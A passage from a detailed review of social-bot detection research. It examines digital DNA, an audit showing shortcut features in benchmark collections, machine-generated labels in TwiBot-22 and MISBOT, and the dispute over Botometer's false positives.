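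If three accounts have the histories ATTTACA, CTTTACT and ACATTAC, the longest run that any two share is TTTAC, with five letters, and the longest that all three share is TTAC, with four. The longest shared run never gets longer as more accounts are included, and among real users it shrinks very quickly. But *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016) reports that 400 of the mayoral bots shared a run of 774 consecutive actions.

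To separate bots from people in a mixed set, the method plots the length of the shared run against the number of accounts that share it. The line stays high while only bots are included and drops steeply once real users have to be added. The method cuts at the steepest drop and labels every account before it a bot. A version that uses labelled examples to choose the cut found 96 per cent of the Amazon bots, up from 86 per cent, and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the genuine accounts.

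A long shared run of actions need not mean that accounts are working together. Cresci and colleagues shuffled each bot's history 1,000 times to test whether bots could evade detection by reordering their actions. The shared runs became shorter but stayed well above those of real users, because most bots mainly repeated one type of action. Two unrelated accounts that never reply or retweet would also share a very long run. The method therefore partly measures how repetitive accounts are, and it could group a harmless news feed with a spam campaign.

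Two features of the collection probably made the test easier. The genuine accounts belonged to people who had replied to a stranger, and replies are one of the three letters, so these people may have had more varied histories than most users. The labels also came from comparing accounts for similar behaviour, which is close to what digital DNA measures, so a bot that behaved differently from the rest of its campaign might not have been labelled a bot.

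### What group detection needs from a dataset

Digital DNA was part of a wider move from judging accounts individually to judging them in groups. In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020), a survey of more than 230 detectors, 2018 was the first year new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors. The reasoning is that one operator's bots share a goal, so a large group of them leaves traces even if each bot is convincing.

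Not every group method can identify individual bots. The method of Viswanath and colleagues compares the joining dates and follower numbers of a whole group with those of ordinary users. It can show that someone has added fake accounts to a candidate's retweeters, but not which accounts are fake.

A dataset must meet several conditions before anyone can test a method like digital DNA on it:

- It must contain many bots from the same operator.
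- It must record each account's actions in order and distinguish tweets, replies and retweets.
- The record must be long and complete, because gaps break up the shared runs.

Many collections fail at least one of these. Feng and colleagues' comparison covered nine collections, and five of them lacked the data to run digital DNA. One of the five, Gilani and colleagues' collection, has no tweets. The protest tweets in Nasim and colleagues' collection would have produced strings of only one or two letters for most accounts.

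Even where the method can run, the dataset can cause a poor result. Based on the accuracy and F1 score that Feng and colleagues report, digital DNA found only about 6 per cent of the bots in TwiBot-20, which keeps each account's latest 200 tweets. That dataset was collected by starting from well-known accounts and following links to other accounts, so it may not contain many bots from any one operator.

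The same study ran digital DNA on all of cresci-2017 and got an accuracy of 40 per cent. This implies that the method found about 17 per cent of the bots and flagged almost no genuine users, although it had found 97 per cent of the mayoral bots in the original test. The collection mixes eight groups of bots, and a single cut at the steepest drop may separate only the most uniform of them. The team behind digital DNA had suggested cutting repeatedly in such cases.

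Group detectors also have weaknesses that no dataset can fix. Cresci notes that small or loosely coordinated groups of bots may give detectors too little information, and that well-coordinated humans can look automated. Memes and viral trends also make people act alike, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). To test for such false alarms, a dataset needs real people who behave alike, and the Roman candidate's genuine supporters would have been ideal.

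*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly proposes testing detectors on harmless users who post as often as bots but do not coordinate. That would be a stricter test for detectors that rely on high activity, but not for those that rely on similarity.

### Campaigns that nobody noticed

The team could search for each campaign in the collection using a politician's tweets, a hashtag or a set of shopping links. Bots that argued for a policy in their own words, without a common link or hashtag, would have left the team with no starting point. Comparing accounts, as the guideline recommends, does not solve this, because annotators must first decide which accounts to compare.

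Recall on this collection therefore measures only how well a detector finds accounts from campaigns that someone had already spotted. The three groups contain 4,912 accounts, but for judging how a detector will do on a new campaign, they are closer to three examples than to 4,912. Cresci makes the same point about the whole field, in which researchers build a new detector only after noticing a new kind of misbehaviour.

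The traces that exposed these campaigns are also becoming easier to hide. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts now vary the intervals between their posts and adapt their language to the communities they enter. A collection built in this way would miss a campaign that did both and avoided a shared link or hashtag, and another collection could include that campaign's bots among its genuine accounts.

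## An audit of eleven benchmark collections

Classifiers score close to 100 per cent on cresci-2017 and nearly as high on the honeypot collection. They may have learned to recognise bots, or only to recognise how the makers of each collection gathered the accounts. To find out which, Hays and colleagues identified 58 papers that used at least one of 11 popular collections, then compared the best published score on each collection with that of a deliberately simple classifier.

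### At most four questions

The simple classifier was a shallow decision tree, which is a short series of yes/no questions about an account. A program builds the tree from labelled accounts by trying many questions at each step and keeping the one that best separates bots from humans.

Suppose a collection has 100 bots and 100 humans. If 60 bots and 10 humans post more than one link per tweet, a question about links classifies 150 of the 200 accounts correctly. If 90 bots and 20 humans have accounts less than a month old, a question about age classifies 170 correctly, so the program chooses age. It then looks for the best question to split each of the two groups, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Finally, it gives every account in a group the label that most accounts in that group have.

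Hays and colleagues limited each tree to four questions per account and preferred fewer when the score was nearly as good. They gave each tree only the kinds of data the best published classifier used. In the table, the published scores come from the differences they report, and the last column shows the accuracy of giving every account the more common label.

| Collection | Questions per account | Tree | Best published | Commoner label |
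|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Honeypot collection | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | none found | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
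| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Ten of the collections had a published accuracy, and the tree came within ten percentage points of the best one on nine of them. The exception, rtbust-2019, contains accounts that retweeted Italian tweets, and its makers identified the bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets. Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data and suspect that a tree with those data would have done much better.

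A high score from one question is suspicious because bots differ so much. The bots in cresci-2017 include bought followers, job advertisers and a politician's fake supporters. These have little in common, so one question is unlikely to separate all of them from people in general. It could easily separate them from the human accounts in the dataset, though, if those accounts shared some peculiarity because of where the researchers found them.

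Cross-validation can't reveal this problem, because the training and test accounts share the peculiarity. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes the same point about shortcuts in text collections and recommends testing on at least one other collection.

### An earthquake, a creation date and a verified badge

In cresci-2017, the accounts that had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" were human, and nearly all the others were bots. Hays and colleagues looked up several of the human accounts and found that each had received a reply from an automated account asking for more information after tweeting the word. The human accounts had come from an earlier study that used Twitter to collect eyewitness reports of natural disasters. Outside this collection, a rule based on this word would label almost everyone a bot, and a real bot could pass as human by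 tweeting it once.

On the same collection, checking whether an account had liked more than 16 tweets worked almost as well, according to Fast Company Middle East. This is a more plausible sign of a person, since there is little reason to program an advertising bot to like anything. But an operator could easily make a bot like 17 tweets, and the rule would flag people who use Twitter only to read.

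On the honeypot collection, a decision tree with two questions per account reached 0.91, and account creation date was an important feature. Few of the polluters had opened their accounts more than a month before the decoys went online in December 2009. Hays and colleagues suggest that spam accounts did not last long because users reported them and Twitter suspended them. If so, a recent creation date was a real sign of spam in 2010. But a fixed cut-off date stops working as time passes, because every account opened since then falls on the polluters' side.

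The date probably does not explain the whole score, since Lee's random forest reached only 76 per cent with profile features, including account age. The tree's other question presumably contributed too.

On TwiBot-20, checking whether Twitter had verified an account gave an accuracy of 0.82. The dataset's makers started from well-known users, so it probably contains many verified accounts. They automatically labelled every verified account human, but discarded other accounts if the crowd workers disagreed too much.

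Hays and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80 for this rule. If the test accounts had about the same share of bots as the whole collection, these scores mean the rule caught nearly all the labelled bots and wrongly flagged about four in ten humans. The rule came within five points of the best published classifier, even though it is useless as a detector because most people on Twitter had no badge.

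### Training on one collection and testing on another

If the simple rules described bots in general, a classifier trained on one collection should work on the others. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests rather than single decision trees, so that a failure could not easily be blamed on too simple a model. They used four counts that nearly all the collections record: an account's followers, the accounts it follows, its tweets, and the Twitter lists that include it.

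Most of the classifiers did no better than chance on a collection they had not seen. Some did worse, which can happen, for example, if the bots in one collection tweet constantly and the bots in another hardly tweet at all. A classifier trained on the first collection will then tend to label the second collection's bots as human.

Hays and colleagues then trained a classifier on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They omitted pan-2019, which consists largely of accounts from the other collections. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

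| Collection left out | Score on the collections used for training | Score on the one left out |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Honeypot collection | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

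The scores in the middle column are for accounts held back from training. They are well below the roughly 0.98 that classifiers reach on a single collection with all its data, so the real drop is from about 0.77 to 0.55. The honeypot test was especially limited because that collection does not record Twitter lists, which left three numbers per account. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that the classifier found about half of the polluters and flagged about four in ten legitimate users.

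Even the score of 0.62 on yang-2013 is worse than it looks. That collection has 1,000 accounts that spread malicious links and 10,000 that did not. Judging by the other published scores, the classifier found nearly all the spammers but also flagged about three-quarters of the legitimate accounts.

Hays and colleagues attribute the better results at the top of the table to shared data or similar methods. The cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 collections contain the same 3,351 bought followers, so a detector trained without one collection still saw those bots in the other. This explanation is less convincing for midterm-2018, which came from Botometer's makers rather than Cresci's team. Its score of 0.77 may reflect real transfer between collections, although its bots had already been easy to separate with a one-question decision tree.

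Some scores are also lower because the collections define bots differently. Most focus on spam and fake followers, and by that standard a classifier trained on them would be right not to flag many of the harmless automated accounts that gilani-2017 labels as bots.

### Telling which collection an account came from

Hays and colleagues also trained trees to predict which collection an account had come from. For spammers from seven sources, the tree reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. One group had liked several tweets while others had liked none, and the bots from the Rome election tweeted in Italian. For bought followers from two sources, a single yes/no question was enough to tell the sources apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

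Separate spam campaigns naturally look different, but the result for humans is more troubling. The human accounts came from six sources, and a decision tree with three questions scored 0.43 at identifying the source, where guessing would give 0.17. Random samples of ordinary users should be hard to tell apart, so the human accounts also carry traces of how researchers chose them.

This matters to social scientists who remove suspected bots before they analyse a discussion. Hays and colleagues warn that a detector might discard people because of when they opened their accounts or because they had liked too few tweets. If those traits are related to the subject of the study, the conclusions will be biased.

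### Leaving out one kind of bot

Hays and colleagues built on the leave-one-botnet-out (LOBO) test, which Echeverría and colleagues had run five years earlier. LOBO tests a classifier on kinds of bot missing from its training data. To stop the largest groups from dominating, Echeverría and colleagues took 500 accounts from each kind of bot and repeated the test 100 times. On average the classifier found 58 per cent of the bots when their kind was missing from the training data, compared with 94 per cent when it was included.

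In a separate run, they then added a few of the missing bots to the training data to see how quickly the classifier learned. The table shows the percentage of the remaining bots that the classifier found. Their descriptions of the mayoral and Talnts bots do not match the account counts, so the table identifies the two groups by size.

| Kind of bot | None in training | 8 in training | 32 in training | 256 in training |
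|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talnts bots | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Accounts posting job offers | 4% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Older spammers posting scam links | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Star Wars bots, which tweet lines from the novels | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Mayoral bots | 65% | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| Honeypot bots from the DARPA competition | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

The classifier missed the crude job advertisers almost as completely as it missed the Talnts bots, which mixed their adverts with harmless tweets. It found most of the mayoral bots, which had fooled nearly all the crowd workers. Whether this classifier found a bot therefore depended on whether the training data happened to contain similar examples, not on how human the bot looked to readers.

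Echeverría and colleagues may have made the problem worse by including each account's ID number among the classifier's features. Twitter assigned these numbers roughly in order of creation, and an operator often creates many bots at once, so a classifier could learn to recognise a botnet by its range of numbers. That would help explain why eight examples were enough for some groups, and why the classifier did so badly on groups it had not seen. It would also resemble the creation-date rule on the honeypot collection.

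The results for the honeypot bots were different. The classifier found 80 per cent of them without any examples and hardly improved with 256. Echeverría and colleagues noticed that these accounts overlapped with real users when they plotted all the accounts by their features. The group probably contained many kinds of account, so examples of a few kinds did not help the classifier much with the rest.

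### What a score means for disguised bots

The earthquake rule shows how a high score can hide a detector's weakness on bots that post ordinary-looking content. An accuracy of 0.98 on 14,368 accounts means about 290 errors. Even if every error was a missed social spambot, the rule would have found more than nine in ten of the 4,912 in cresci-2017. Crowd workers who read the profiles and tweets found 23.5 per cent. The rule only recognised a group of people who had once felt an earthquake, and did not see through the bots' disguise.

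A more complicated classifier can do the same thing less visibly. If it uses tweet text, it may learn "earthquake" along with hundreds of real signs of spam, and its score will not show which ones it relied on. To check, a researcher could replace the human accounts with a random sample of users and count how many the classifier flags. Hays and colleagues recommend training a simple tree alongside any new classifier, which takes less work and would have exposed all three of these rules.

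A low score can be misleading for the same reason. Nasim and colleagues' link-diversity method could not use creation dates or following behaviour, whose peculiarities made the honeypot polluters easy for Lee's classifier to detect. The gap between the link-diversity method's inconclusive result and Lee's 98 per cent is therefore not a fair measure of how well the two methods recognise polluting content.

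The choice of accounts could even make a sound method look bad. Suppose many of the earthquake witnesses had shared the same page from a seismology service and few other links. Their diversity scores would be similar, so the link-diversity method would flag them as a campaign. The method would then fail on cresci-2017 more because of the choice of human accounts than because of the bots.

### The reply from the makers of cresci-2017

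Cresci and colleagues answered the audit in *Demystifying Misconceptions*. The first version, from March 2023, was by the five researchers who had built cresci-2017. Two of Botometer's makers co-wrote the journal version, published in September 2025, which takes its examples from several recent studies.

They agree that classifiers trained on labelled accounts perform poorly on new kinds of bot, and point out that LOBO and their own work had already shown this. They object that Hays and colleagues present bot detection as an apparent success, though many researchers had warned that it was unsolved. Some of their more specific objections are stronger than others.

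The most technical objection is that the earthquake tree is "a textbook example of information leakage", meaning that it used information that would not be available when classifying a new account. Cresci and colleagues write that the audit gave the tree the keyword used to collect the humans. Hays and colleagues instead report that the program could choose any word in the tweets as a question, that it picked "earthquake", and that they looked for the reason afterwards. The text of a new account's tweets is also available when classifying it. Cresci and colleagues are right that the connection between the word and being human is spurious, but the audit made the same point.

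They also call it unfair to compare a tree fitted to one collection with more general detectors, which they assume would do better on other data. The audit did not claim that the trees were useful detectors. But when a tree matches a detector's score, the score can't rule out that the detector uses the same shortcut, though the match doesn't prove that it does.

A stronger objection is that the audit tested only classifiers that learn from labels, yet drew conclusions about bot detection in general. Methods such as digital DNA do not train on labels, so they cannot learn the earthquake rule. But their scores still depend on which humans are in the collection, and all the humans in cresci-2017 had replied to a stranger.

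Christopher Bouzy, founder of the detection tool Bot Sentinel, made a similar complaint to Fast Company Middle East, saying that bot detection involves more than machine learning.

Cresci and colleagues mainly argue that a collection of bots will look biased however carefully researchers gather it, because one operator creates a group of bots for one purpose and the bots in that group naturally share unusual traits. A complete collection would need a random sample of all bots, which nobody can draw while operators hide their bots and some campaigns remain unknown.

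This is a good explanation for why spammers from different collections look different, and a good reason not to expect a complete benchmark. It does not explain the earthquake or the verified badge, which come from the human accounts. Researchers can find ordinary people without knowing anything about hidden botnets, so they could have avoided both problems, or at least described them clearly.

The description of cresci-2017 was also in dispute. Cresci and colleagues note that their 2017 paper had said the human accounts came from a separate study, and that the audit named the wrong study. Hays and colleagues corrected the reference in a later version. Even a reader who knew about the earlier study would not have guessed that one word from it could separate the classes.

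### Training on 13 collections at once

Hays and colleagues predicted that adding even many more collections would not produce much better detectors if researchers gathered the data in the same way. Researchers have since tried to overcome this limit by changing how detectors learn.

*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) split one collection, MGTAB, into ten communities of connected users. Detectors that learned from labels and the network of connections performed poorly when trained on one community and tested on another, even though all the communities came from the same collection. Detectors that first learned general patterns without labels did better.

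Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, unified 15 collections, trained on 13 and tested on two newer ones. One test collection was TwiBot-20, and the other was Fox-2023, whose bots write with language models. The method has four main steps:

1. Turn each account's profile into text in a standard format, with a placeholder for anything the collection did not record.
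2. Have a large language model summarise the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose.
3. Train a smaller language model on both texts to label the account as bot or human.
4. During that training, penalise the model if another program can tell from its internal representation which collection the account came from, and reward it for representing bots from different collections similarly, and likewise humans.

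The last step targets the problem that Hays and colleagues exposed with their decision trees. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and for humans.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on profile data | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Neural network on profile data | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Language model (RoBERTa) on posts | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Same training as the new method, without step 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
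| New method, profile only | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| New method, profile and summaries of posts | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Transfer improved on both test collections, and by a large amount on Fox-2023. The random forest scored 0.23 there, which is worse than guessing and is what a reversed pattern would produce. The new method avoided this problem. Without step 4, its results on Fox-2023 also varied widely between runs, so the extra training made them more stable.

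The result on TwiBot-20 is less impressive. The new method's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for checking whether an account has a verified badge. The badge rule's macro-F1 works out at about 0.80, also slightly higher than the new method's. The badge rule was learned on TwiBot-20 itself, while the new method saw none of its accounts, so coming close is an achievement. But the new method may have done so by learning the same rule. Qiao and colleagues mention verification status as an example of profile data, and one of their training collections consists of verified celebrities, all labelled human.

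Two other results from Qiao and colleagues fit this suspicion. Adding post summaries made no difference on TwiBot-20. When they randomly hid a further 60 per cent of the profile data and kept the summaries, macro-F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.50. The detector relied mostly on the profile in that collection, so its score is poor evidence that it could recognise a bot from ordinary-looking posts. Repeating the test with verification status removed from every collection would show how much of the transfer depends on it.

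The honeypot collection was not among the 15, so the 0.57 that Hays and colleagues obtained on it with three numbers per account can't be compared with a result from the new method. Testing the new method on it would be informative, because the polluters' labels came from decoys, whereas TwiBot-20's labels came from crowd workers and the verified badge.

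## Labels produced by other detectors

Hand-labelling a million accounts is too expensive, so most labels in the largest collections come from earlier detectors, which were themselves trained on older labels. A bot that all of these detectors miss is labelled human in the new collection, and a person they wrongly flag is labelled a bot.

### Botometer's score and the threshold habit

The detector that researchers use most often in this way is Botometer, first called BotOrNot. Varol and colleagues describe the 2017 version, which collected an account's latest 200 tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it, then calculated 1,150 features of six kinds:

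- Profile features include the length of the name, the age of the account and whether it still has the default picture.
- Friend features describe the accounts with which it exchanges retweets and mentions, such as their languages and popularity.
- Network features describe the shape of the surrounding networks of retweets, mentions and hashtags.
- Timing features include the gaps between tweets.
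- Content features include the number of words per tweet and the proportion of verbs and pronouns.
- Sentiment features estimate how emotional the tweets are.

None of these features measures whether a tweet makes sense or fits the discussion, so a bot that copies real people's tweets would look normal on most of the content features.

A random forest turns the features into a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the account resembles the bots in the training data. By 2019 that data held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as humans, and the largest group of bots came from the honeypot collection.

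To turn a detector's scores into labels, users have to choose a threshold and call every account above it a bot. Varol and colleagues picked the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly. Their estimate of the share of bots among 14 million active English-speaking accounts ranged from 9 to 15 per cent, a difference of about 840,000 accounts, depending on which accounts they had trained on. Varol (2023) later argued in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?* that the definition of a bot, the detection method and the choice of accounts all affect such estimates.

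Many users set the Botometer threshold at 0.5. The American polling organisation Pew Research Center used 0.43, and its *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* reports that a threshold near 0.43 was the most accurate on 206 accounts that a third party had labelled. A sample of that size cannot show which of two thresholds is better if their accuracy differs by only one or two percentage points.

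### TwiBot-22

For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues combined many detectors instead of relying on one. They started from the Twitter account of NeurIPS, an AI conference, and followed connections outward until they had a million users. They then labelled the accounts in six steps:

1. Five researchers judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, and the majority decided the label.
2. The team wrote eight rules based on signs such as spam keywords and verified badges.
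3. It trained seven classifiers on 800 of the 1,000 accounts. Three used profile data. The other four were neural networks that encoded each user's information, and three of those also used the connections between accounts.
4. It discarded the 40 per cent of each classifier's predictions that were least certain. If *p* is the predicted probability that an account is a bot, the uncertainty is −(*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)), which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.20 when *p* is 0.95.
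5. A program called Snorkel estimated how far to trust each rule and classifier, and combined their votes into a probability for each account.
6. A final neural network learned from these probabilities and labelled 139,943 accounts as bots and 860,057 as humans.

The final labels matched the researchers' labels on 90.5 per cent of the 200 accounts held back for testing, but calling every account human would probably have matched about 89 per cent of all 1,000 expert labels. This estimate comes from the team's scores for several detectors against those 1,000 labels. Most of the scores are consistent with each other only if the researchers labelled about 107 accounts as bots.

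The software also labelled more accounts as bots than the researchers did, 14 per cent compared with about 11. If the 1,000 accounts were typical, the researchers would have classed at least 33,000 of the labelled bots as human.

Many labels depended on a single classifier. The team removed the classifiers one at a time and counted how many labels changed. Removing one changed about 50,000 of the 127,000 bot labels to human, and the total number of bots fell to roughly 81,000. Removing another raised the total to about 186,000. Removing the rule about verified badges changed fewer than 5,000 labels, so the shortcut that worked on TwiBot-20 matters much less here.

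Feng and colleagues compare their 90.5 per cent accuracy figure for TwiBot-22's labels with an "80% accuracy standard" in TwiBot-20. The 80 per cent was the score crowd workers needed to qualify, so it does not measure the accuracy of TwiBot-20's labels. Veit and Lones (2025) repeat the comparison in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, where they state that TwiBot-22's labels are 10.5 per cent more accurate, which is 90.5 minus 80.

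### A bot that every detector misses

Suppose three detectors vote on four accounts and the majority decides each label. A researcher then tests a new method that classifies all four correctly.

| Account | Votes of the three detectors | Label | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher who posts about football | human, human, human | human | human |
| A bot that posts lottery links | bot, bot, bot | bot | bot |
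| A bot that reposts one news site | bot, human, bot | bot | bot |
| A bot that chats about a protest | human, human, human | human | bot |

The collection labels the chatting bot as human, so the new method's correct flag counts as a false alarm. The method's published accuracy is 75 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent. The first of the three detectors, which missed the chatting bot, scores 100 per cent on both.

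Weighting the votes could change the label of the account that reposts news, because the detectors disagreed about it, but it can't change the label of an account that all three detectors called human. A final classifier like the one in TwiBot-22 could still label such an account a bot, but only if it resembled other accounts that the detectors had flagged.

Adding more detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. The seven classifiers used to label TwiBot-22 were all trained on the same 800 accounts, so if the researchers missed a kind of bot in those accounts, all seven would probably miss it too.

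Machine-made labels may also favour detectors similar to those that produced them. Of the 35 detectors that Feng and colleagues tested on TwiBot-22, the three most accurate were BotRGCN, GAT and GCN. These were also the three types of neural network used in labelling the dataset that drew on connections between accounts. On TwiBot-20, which crowd workers labelled, the same three came fifth, eighth and thirteenth. The team concluded that methods using connections are generally the most effective. That may be right, but three other such methods beat GAT and GCN on TwiBot-20 and fell behind them on TwiBot-22, which looks more like an advantage for the methods used in labelling.

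Botometer was 49.9 per cent accurate on TwiBot-22, whereas a detector that flagged almost nobody was 70.6 per cent accurate. The published scores imply that Botometer found about 64 per cent of the labelled bots and flagged 56 per cent of the labelled humans. Either Botometer or the labels must be wrong about many accounts, and the scores alone cannot show which.

TwiBot-22 is still a standard test, and Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, use it as their main benchmark for a detector that combines text, profiles and connections. The detector's AUC was 0.93 on TwiBot-20 but only 0.78 on TwiBot-22. Qian and colleagues regard TwiBot-22 as a severe case of conflict between human-like text and suspicious behaviour, while Feng and colleagues had suggested that newer bots are better disguised. Wrong labels would also lower the score, and neither team's results rule that out.

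Veit and Lones found that adding each user's three latest tweets to the profile data did not improve the accuracy of any language model they tested on TwiBot-22. They attribute this to noise in the text. But three classifiers that used only profile data helped produce the dataset's labels, so a detector may need little beyond profile data to reproduce them.

### MISBOT

Three of the people who built TwiBot-22 also worked on MISBOT, a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo described in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024). MISBOT started with far more human labels than TwiBot-22. The researchers recruited 315 annotators, gave them a guide to the signs of a bot, and mixed 20 obvious cases into each person's work. The 300 annotators who got more than 80 per cent of these cases right labelled 100,000 random accounts, with three people judging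 each one.

The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. If the share of accounts they labelled as bots was close to the share in the final labels, any two of them agreed on roughly 73 per cent of accounts. The screening test used only obvious cases, so it did not measure whether they could recognise disguised bots. Crowd workers who had passed a similar test missed most of the social spambots in cresci-2017.

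The team then dropped more than half of the accounts as inactive, partly because annotators had too little to judge them by. This left 18,132 bots and 30,404 genuine accounts, on which the team trained several detectors. It kept the four that were at least 80 per cent accurate and averaged their predictions. This combined detector matched 85 per cent of the annotators' labels on test accounts, while labelling every account genuine would have matched 63 per cent. The team ran the combined detector on 411,635 active accounts that had helped spread true or false stories, and it labelled 65,749 of them as bots.

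Wan and colleagues admit that their labeller "might miss several social bots". Their check suggests that it could have missed tens of thousands. One expert judged 50 accounts labelled as bots and 50 labelled as genuine, and agreed with the software on 87 of the 100 (a kappa of 0.74). If seven of the 13 disagreements were people labelled as bots and six were bots labelled as genuine, then 12 per cent of the accounts labelled genuine in the sample were bots. At that rate, about 41,500 of the 345,886 accounts labelled genuine in the full dataset would be bots, and the labeller would have found only 58 per cent of all the bots.

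The missed bots could change the study's conclusions. The labeller classified 13.7 per cent of the active accounts that spread misinformation as bots, compared with 16.7 per cent of those that spread real information. The difference would disappear if the labeller had missed about 2,900 extra bots among the 95,360 accounts in the misinformation group. Disguised bots could well be more common in that group, because someone spreading a false story has more reason to hide.

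### People counted as bots

The dispute over Botometer has mostly concerned the opposite mistake, flagging people as bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected Botometer scores over time for 4,134 accounts in two languages, from three sets of verified bots and two of verified humans. They found that the scores varied enough to produce both missed bots and false alarms, even with very cautious thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an account that scores 0.48 one week and 0.52 the next changes from human to bot, even if it is run the same way. Botometer had been trained on some of these accounts, so it should have done better on them than on unfamiliar ones.

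Gallwitz and Kreil, in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that counting accounts that score above a threshold is circular, because any rule for deciding whether an account is a bot depends on how common bots are. Suppose an account's behaviour is three times as common among bots as among people. The account has a 75 per cent chance of being a bot if half of all accounts are bots, but a 35 per cent chance if 15 per cent are. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming how common bots are, and researchers who expect many bots can choose one that labels many accounts as bots.

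Researchers can correct a detector's raw count of bots if they know its error rates. Suppose a detector finds 60 per cent of bots, wrongly flags 10 per cent of people, and flags 15 per cent of the accounts in a discussion. The true share of bots is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. The error rates have to come from hand-checked accounts in the same discussion, because a detector's error rates vary widely between groups. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61 per cent of the bots in Botwiki, a public catalogue.

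The strongest evidence in Gallwitz and Kreil's paper comes from checking flagged accounts by hand. One check concerned a study by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil could not get the list of accounts, so they repeated the count in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, and Botometer flagged 51.8 per cent of the followers. They examined every 2,500th flagged account. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum.

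For the other check, Adam Dunn's team did share the accounts it had counted as bots in a study of vaccine-critical tweets. Gallwitz and Kreil found doctors, nurses and researchers among them, and confirmed many of their identities through employers' websites and photographs. They also cite two studies in which other researchers checked Botometer's results on debates about the pandemic.

| Accounts that Botometer flagged | Checked by hand | Automated |
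|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Authors of tweets about vaccines | 121 | 5 |
| People discussing masks | 29 | 0 |
| People discussing COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Only 6 of the 327 flagged accounts were automated. Five of those were among the vaccine tweeters, and none of the five was spreading disinformation. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that studies based on Botometer had investigated "false positives and artifacts", and said they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

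### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues answered these criticisms in their response to the audit. They object that the accounts of public figures, often run by media teams, are weak evidence about ordinary users. This objection weakens the figures for Nobel laureates but not the hand checks, which sampled whatever accounts Botometer had flagged.

They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of shifting their criteria by treating suspended accounts as human or ignoring them, and by counting accounts that post through other apps as human. Eleven of the accounts sampled from the vaccine study had disappeared before anyone could check them. If all 11 were bots, the sample would contain 16 bots among 132 accounts, or 12 per cent. Among the party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that had posted through a game or another social network. Counting those as bots would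 give 8 out of 109. Even with these changes, most of the flagged accounts in both samples belonged to people.

The reply is much stronger on whether malicious bots exist. Cresci and colleagues point out that Gallwitz and Kreil drew conclusions about a whole field from one detector. They cite cases where platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and others where a platform's independent removals matched researchers' findings. They also mention a 2014 warning to investors from the American financial regulator, but it followed earlier research, so it isn't independent confirmation. The mayoral bots in cresci-2017, which posed as ordinary people to promote a real candidate, are a clearer counterexample.

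Checking flagged accounts also cannot show that a discussion contains no bots. Gallwitz and Kreil estimated that the German parties had no bot followers, assuming that bots would be at least as common among the flagged accounts as among the rest. That is reasonable for crude bots, but a disguised bot may score lower than a person who has tweeted once. Even among the flagged accounts, finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible with up to about 2.7 per cent of them, or 7,300 accounts, being bots.

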